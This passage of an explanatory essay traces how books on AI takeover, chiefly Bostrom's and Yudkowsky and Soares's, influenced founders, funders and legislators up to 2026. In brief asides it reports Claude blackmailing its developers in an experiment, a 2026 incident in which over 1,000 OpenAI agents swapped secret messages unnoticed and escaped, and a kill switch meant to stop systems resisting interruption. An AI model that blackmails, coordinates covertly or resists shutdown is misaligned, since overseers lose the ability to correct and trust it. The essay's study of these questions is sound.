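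Even so, his account is more useful than most because he wrote it about two years after the events, named other possible causes besides the book, and admitted to having been wrong for years. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen American adults would have had a one in 265,000 chance of including him, and would have given his opinion the same weight as anyone else's. He later joined Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on the company's policy for deciding which safeguards more powerful models need.

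### Founders and researchers

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, is the best-documented reader of an older book. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *WIRED* in 2000, he wrote that his unease began the day in 1998 when he met Kurzweil, who gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A passage about dependence on machines troubled him most, and he learned only on the next page that Ted Kaczynski had written it. Joy then read Moravec too, and proposed that scientists give up some lines of research.

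Shane Legg read the same book, one of the most hopeful on the list, at about the same time, but he joined the field instead of calling for a stop. He has said he decided to work on general AI because Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and said the following year that AI was his number one risk for the century.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview that reading *Superintelligence* in 2016 made the problem real to him, though he had also grown up on science fiction. Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI's launch. In 2023 he credited Yudkowsky, whose writing was then mostly online, with getting many people interested in general AI and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was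 partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted the company shut down, but if he meant it, warnings about takeover sped up AI development when they were meant to slow it.

Other influential people credit something besides a book. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helped start both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre, came to the subject through Yudkowsky's online essays. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the best-known researchers to become alarmed in 2023, nine years after *Superintelligence* was published. Both said that the abilities of new language models had changed their minds.

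No representative survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers which book, if any, brought them into the field. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* attributes many career changes and millions of dollars in donations to the classic arguments, of which Bostrom's was the most fully developed. Garfinkel, who worked at Bostrom's institute, thought those arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money and effort depended on them.

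A survey of people already in the field would also exaggerate the books' effect. Suppose 1,000 students read *Superintelligence*. Fifty of them were going into AI safety anyway, and the book persuades ten more. If half of the fifty later credit the book because it makes a tidy story, 35 people will say it brought them in, although it persuaded only ten. The survey would also leave out the 940 who read the book and did something else.

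The novelist Jude Mace, whom Oxford quotes, traced the interest behind *The Seed of the Violet Tree* to Bostrom's book. This link is as direct as any on the list, though less consequential.

### Readers who were not persuaded

Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Gates, was as rich and as interested in AI as most of the converts. In 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* with an article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". They argued that understanding intelligence gets harder the further scientists go, so progress would not keep accelerating. Allen then funded his own AI institute and hired Oren Etzioni to run it. Etzioni later polled senior researchers to show that they disagreed with Bostrom. Open Philanthropy's grants may count as an effect of these books, but Allen, a sceptical reader, was funding AI research too.

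Personal contact did not always persuade people better than print. Some founders of AI companies heard the argument directly from the people who developed it and still started their companies. In the podcast with Bateman, Nate Soares recalls that people at his institute talked to these founders beforehand, often giving advice that the founders ignored.

### Endorsing the 2025 book

The Future of Humanity Institute promoted *Superintelligence* with Musk's tweet and Gates's recommendation, much as publishers ask well-known people for praise to print on a cover. Such quotations are poor evidence that a book changed anyone's mind, because people rarely mention what they thought before reading it, though they are better evidence of which opinions a respectable person can express in public.

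*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did surprisingly well at winning endorsements. Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics with no background in AI safety, recommended it as a compelling account of the risks that AI "could" pose, which is milder than the title. A blog post by Bayesian Investor, written before the book came out, quotes someone involved in collecting the endorsements, who thought they had approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This count is useful because covers usually show only the successes. The book's team presumably approached people who seemed likely to agree, but five out of seven is still a lot for a book that proposes military force against forbidden data centres.

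Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, gave the qualified statement. He doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but said his doubt might be a failure of imagination. Like Bernanke, he was out of office and risked less by speaking than a serving official would have.

The blogger, an investor, disliked the book's title as overconfident and had ordered the book but not yet read it. The same post mentions a $30,000 donation to a group that advises Congress on AI. The donation came before the blogger read the book, but a survey of its readers a year later would still have counted the blogger as a generous donor.

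## What governments and parliaments took from the books

A book's influence is easier to trace in governments than among billionaires, because parliamentary committees publish their evidence, footnotes and transcripts. A book that changed a policy has a fair chance of appearing in those records. Takeover books rarely appear there, although their authors do, mostly as witnesses and campaigners. Politicians who worry about losing control of machines usually cite scientists, films, company executives or a recent accident.

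| Date | Document or event | Trace of the books |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | European Parliament's draft on robots | A similar warning, alongside *Frankenstein* and Asimov |
| October 2016 | White House report on AI | The term "intelligence explosion" and Bostrom's survey |
| October 2016 | House of Commons report | A quotation from an article by Russell, Tegmark and others |
| February 2017 | European Parliament's final resolution | The warning has shrunk to half a sentence |
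| April 2018 | House of Lords report | Bostrom testified, but the committee set superintelligence aside |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | The term "alignment" |
| June 2025 | US House hearing on AI and China | The term "superintelligence" |
| By January 2026 | Another congressional hearing | A member holds up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar's bill | The term "superintelligence" and a ban like the one in the 2025 book |

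### The survival of the species

In May 2016, Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission to propose laws on robots (Delvaux, 2016). It is mostly about liability, such as who should pay when a machine that makes its own decisions injures someone. But Delvaux also warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades. If people had not prepared for this, she wrote, they might lose control of their creation, and perhaps the ability to ensure "the survival of the species".

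The warning resembles Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*, published less than two years earlier, but Delvaux gave no source for it. The works she did mention were much older: *Frankenstein*, the legend of the Golem of Prague, Karel Čapek's robots and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which she printed in a footnote. Experts consulted by her working group may have read Bostrom, but the text doesn't show whether any of them had.

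Several of her colleagues wanted to weaken the sentence. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a list of changes that members proposed that October, includes five to it. Three liberals, among them the future Estonian prime minister Kaja Kallas, wanted to delete it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep only the claim that AI could surpass human intellect. Delvaux herself proposed a "long-term perspective" instead of a few decades, and two other members suggested milder wording.

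*Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the European Parliament adopted in February 2017, includes Voss's cut and Delvaux's longer timescale. The remaining passage says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, without indicating why that might matter. The resolution still mentions *Frankenstein*, although the same three liberals had wanted to delete that reference too.

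Parliament did add a demand that people keep control of intelligent machines "at all times", and it called for research into long-term risks. Someone who agreed with Bostrom might have accepted this as a compromise, but once the clause about survival was gone, an official could easily read the demand for control as a rule about safety switches on factory robots.

### Two reports on one day

On 12 October 2016, the White House and a House of Commons committee both published reports on AI. The American one, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an intelligence explosion that could end in human extinction, and credits the idea to science fiction and recent remarks by industry leaders. It uses Müller and Bostrom's survey as an example of how a government could track expert opinion. But it concludes that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current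 policy, because the sensible policies for the next few years would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

That argument was good in 2016, when nearly everyone would have welcomed more money for security and safety research. It doesn't support measures that make sense only if the danger is real, such as a ban.

In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee gave more of a hearing to people who worried about takeover. Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centre and two allied groups sent joint evidence, one of 67 written submissions, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute appeared in person. The committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), quotes a warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". The warning comes from Stephen Hawking's 2014 article with Stuart Russell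 and Max Tegmark, who had not yet written their books on takeover.

The MPs also described a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics to let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to prevent interruptions. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong worked on the switch, so research on a problem from *Superintelligence* reached Parliament even though the book had no part in the discussion.

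Most of the report is about jobs, skills, bias and driverless cars. Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, said that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). The Independent headlined its article *Government is completely unprepared for the coming robot takeover, MPs warn*, but the article reported the committee's complaint that Britain had no plan for teaching workers new skills (Griffin, 2016).

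### Oxford's claims about Parliament

The University of Oxford, in the case study that also supplied the sales figures for *Superintelligence*, says Cotton-Barratt's testimony informed the MPs' main recommendation, a standing commission on AI. This is fair but incomplete. Bostrom's institute and its allies had proposed a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on IVF in the 1980s, and the committee cited them. But it also cited Nesta, an innovation charity that had published its own proposal for a machine intelligence commission in February 2016, a month before the inquiry began. The MPs wanted their commission to look at the social, ethical and legal effects of AI in general. Oxford dates the testimony to 24 March, which seems to be wrong, since the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) is from 24 May.

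Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee in October 2017. The committee recommended more funding for PhD places in AI and a rule that applicants for research grants must show they understand how others could misuse their work. Oxford links both recommendations to his testimony and his institute's written evidence.

It is odd to credit Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, with the PhD places. More doctoral students in machine learning would probably speed up AI in general, whereas he wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies. A more obvious source is a government-commissioned review that had asked for at least 200 more PhD places that same month. The rule about misuse is closer to the institute's work, because several of its researchers helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. But the Lords could worry about people misusing AI without expecting AI to take over.

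Bostrom did not persuade the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence itself. In a passage of *AI in the UK* (2018) that Oxford did not mention, the peers wrote that they had discussed machines far cleverer than people but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane".

Its third example is a group of MPs and peers with an interest in AI, which recommended considering the subject both nationally and internationally. The group had quoted Allan Dafoe, then at Bostrom's institute, saying that AI was both a national and an international issue, which probably no one would dispute.

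Oxford's examples show that the institute's staff were useful witnesses, and the book's fame may have helped get them invited, but none of the recommendations depended on the book's argument.

### Twenty-two words in 2023

In 2023, heads of government began quoting a one-sentence statement about extinction, rather than a book. Researchers and executives had signed the 22-word statement that May. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in September, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did so in October. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The title of Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk also includes "global priority", but the phrase is common enough that this could be a coincidence.

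At Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. It mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" but not extinction. Russell had helped make "alignment" a standard term, although thousands of research papers were using it by then.

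At a US hearing in May that year, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark by Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The remark came from the same 2015 blog post in which Altman had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A version of the book's conclusion had thus reached the Senate nine years after its publication, though Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. In July, Russell made his own case to Blumenthal's subcommittee, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei.

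### *The Matrix* in Congress

By June 2025, some members of Congress understood the claim that AI could take over. At a hearing on AI that month, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, played a clip from *The Matrix*. He explained that it showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army", according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He then announced a bill that would require human-level AI to be aligned with human values.

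Mark Beall, a witness from the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage, and the other was "humanity against time", a race to deal with superintelligence before anybody lost control of it. He cited Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and mentioned AI developers who talked about "summoning the demon", Elon Musk's comparison.

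Beall named Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, an enthusiastic book about machine learning. He had seen it on a shelf behind Xi Jinping during a televised speech in 2018 and took it as a sign that China's leaders were serious about AI. They were, but the book's presence on the shelf is poor evidence that anyone had read it.

The newsletter Transformer's account of the hearing, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, describes lawmakers asking questions that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of its AI and leave the world facing an independent machine. Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed its developers. Dusty Johnson thought the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out three months later, so it can't have caused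 any of this.

The book's clearest endorsement in Congress came a few months after it was published, when Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held it up at a hearing and recommended it. He said the title told you everything, and complained that the AI companies were not really focused on the problem the book describes.

Sherman had already held the same view for almost two decades, so he is not an ideal example of a book influencing a lawmaker. In a 2007 speech, he called engineered intelligence more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected computers to help design better computers, and he thought a malevolent machine could be dangerous even if it stayed in a box, because someone would sell it a pair of hands for a good stock tip. His timescale of about 25 years came from experts who had testified to the House Science Committee. Ray Kurzweil, one of the most optimistic authors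 on the subject, had a similar forecast and testified there in 2003, so he may have contributed to Sherman's concern.

The new book gave Sherman a prop. That has some value, because a printed book from a major publisher makes an odd-sounding worry look respectable. But members of Congress use all sorts of props. In 2015 Senator James Inhofe brought a snowball to the Senate to cast doubt on global warming.

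Some people who had worked on AI risk for years learned of Sherman's 2007 speech only after he held up the book. They had mostly ruled out political advocacy, so nobody had looked for sympathetic members of Congress.

### What 535 members have said

The picture of Sherman with the book inspired an amateur study of all members of Congress in January 2026. For a few hundred dollars, its author used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements about AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the members on how seriously they took human-level AI, how much they worried about a risk to all of humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

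Roughly 20 members of Congress, about 4 percent, took human-level AI seriously. For 151 members, more than a quarter, Claude found no substantial statement about AI. Taking the technology seriously had little to do with party, but most of those who worried most about humanity were Democrats. Three of the members with the strongest grasp of AI safety had some technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was taking a master's course in machine learning at 75.

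The study's author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores. No person scored the same statements independently, so nobody knows how often a human would have disagreed with GPT-4o. The published list also looks generous. Seven of the 21 members on it cared mainly or only about beating China. One of the seven, Eric Burlison, is quoted only as expecting AI to be among the century's most consequential technologies, which hardly anyone would dispute. Members may also have views they have never stated in public.

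The quotations are more informative than the scores, and none of them mentions a book. Beyer referred to Geoffrey Hinton, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz to experts who had helped create the technology. Foster compared AI with living things that have evolved to deceive. Dan Crenshaw's entry comes closest to a link with the books, as it rests on a podcast he recorded with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023.

### September 2026

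On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that people who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before.

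Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for much the same thing a year earlier, but the announcement doesn't mention them. Sanders and Casar relied on recent events, above all the Hugging Face incident that had horrified focus groups in August. They said that over 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had taken part and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also lists promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or delay if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep them.

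The new agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", but Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be too late to destroy a superintelligence once one exists. This suggests that whoever planned the bill was not working from the book.

Five days after the announcement, Jacob Coxon posted that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher and given up his shares. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several current employees backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, Reuters reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

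Within three days, dozens of members had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Lieu promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks.

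None of this was likely to become law quickly. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill about data centres. President Trump said he was not concerned. Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027 if they won.

The senior Democrat on one committee was not alarmed either, and told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Soares argues that politicians take blunt warnings better than his sympathisers expect. Dozens of members' reactions that week supported his argument, and at least one contradicted it. But the members were reacting to a man who had just left an AI company, and they might have been less patient with an author.

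### Spies and peers in Britain

British politicians now tend to cite official sources. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd told Parliament on the government's behalf that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". In the House of Lords exchange *Superintelligent AI* in January 2026, a peer quoted the head of MI5, the security service, and the government's AI Security Institute on machines that escape human control. In a longer debate that month, *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko said that the best definition of superintelligence came, paradoxically, from a paper by Google DeepMind, a company that is trying to build it. Bostrom had published a definition in an Oxford University Press book more than a decade earlier.

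Writers of these books still figure in political discussion of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights quoted Hawking and then introduced one of its witnesses, Roman Yampolskiy, as the author of *Artificial Superintelligence*. When Dido Harding suggested in a Lords debate that the government set up an inquiry like Warnock's, the *No sacred cows* columnist in The Spectator nominated Bostrom to run it. Bostrom's institute had asked for that kind of inquiry ten years earlier.

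On 30 November 2026, in a statement headed "We need to draw a line in the sand", Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Good and Bostrom called this an intelligence explosion, but Burnham could equally have heard of the idea from the AI companies.

### Books, insiders and lobbyists

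Some critics think the idea of AI takeover reached government through funding. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics complained that this network drew officials' attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would protect the leading AI companies. Defenders replied that Congress badly needed people who understood AI, and that the fellows worked for the offices that took them on.

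Advocacy has become more open since then. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians by December 2025 to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The Lords debated superintelligence the following month. In the United States, groups such as Beall's now send their own witnesses to hearings.

The critics are surely right that a fellow who drafts a member's questions influences a hearing more than a book the member hasn't read. But money doesn't explain everything. Lobbyists didn't cause OpenAI's agents to escape, and the other side had plenty of money too. In June 2025, technology companies and their allies wanted Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, was spending at least $1 million on advertisements in support, according to Transformer. The Senate rejected the plan by 99 votes to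 1. The 2026 bill would also halt the leading companies' most advanced work, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the network protects them.

The books' influence is also hard to separate from that of personal and professional networks. Open Philanthropy took up AI risk partly because of how experts received *Superintelligence*. Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's founders says Bostrom's book made the problem real to him. The insiders who alarmed Congress in September 2026 were therefore not entirely independent of the books' authors.

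Still, the insiders got a response that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had not. In January 2026, four months after the book came out, about 20 members were on record as taking human-level AI seriously. Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens demanded action. The two numbers measure different things, and the summer's incidents had made members more willing to believe him. But Coxon also had an advantage no author could match, because he had worked inside the company and speaking out cost him money.

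Counting citations would not show how much credit the books deserve. Databases such as Overton record which works policy documents cite, but they would count the 2016 White House report as a citation of Bostrom's survey even though the report said his worry should hardly affect policy. Sanders's announcement would not count, although it proposes to ban superintelligence, which is the title of Bostrom's book.

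The word "superintelligence" may be the most practical thing governments have taken from the books, but they have not defined it very carefully. Sanders's office describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", without specifying by how much or at what. AI had already outdone the best human mathematicians on some problems, so a company's lawyers and a prosecutor could reasonably disagree about whether the ban applied to existing systems. Bostrom's definition, which requires a machine to be far ahead of people in nearly every field, would leave less room for disagreement.
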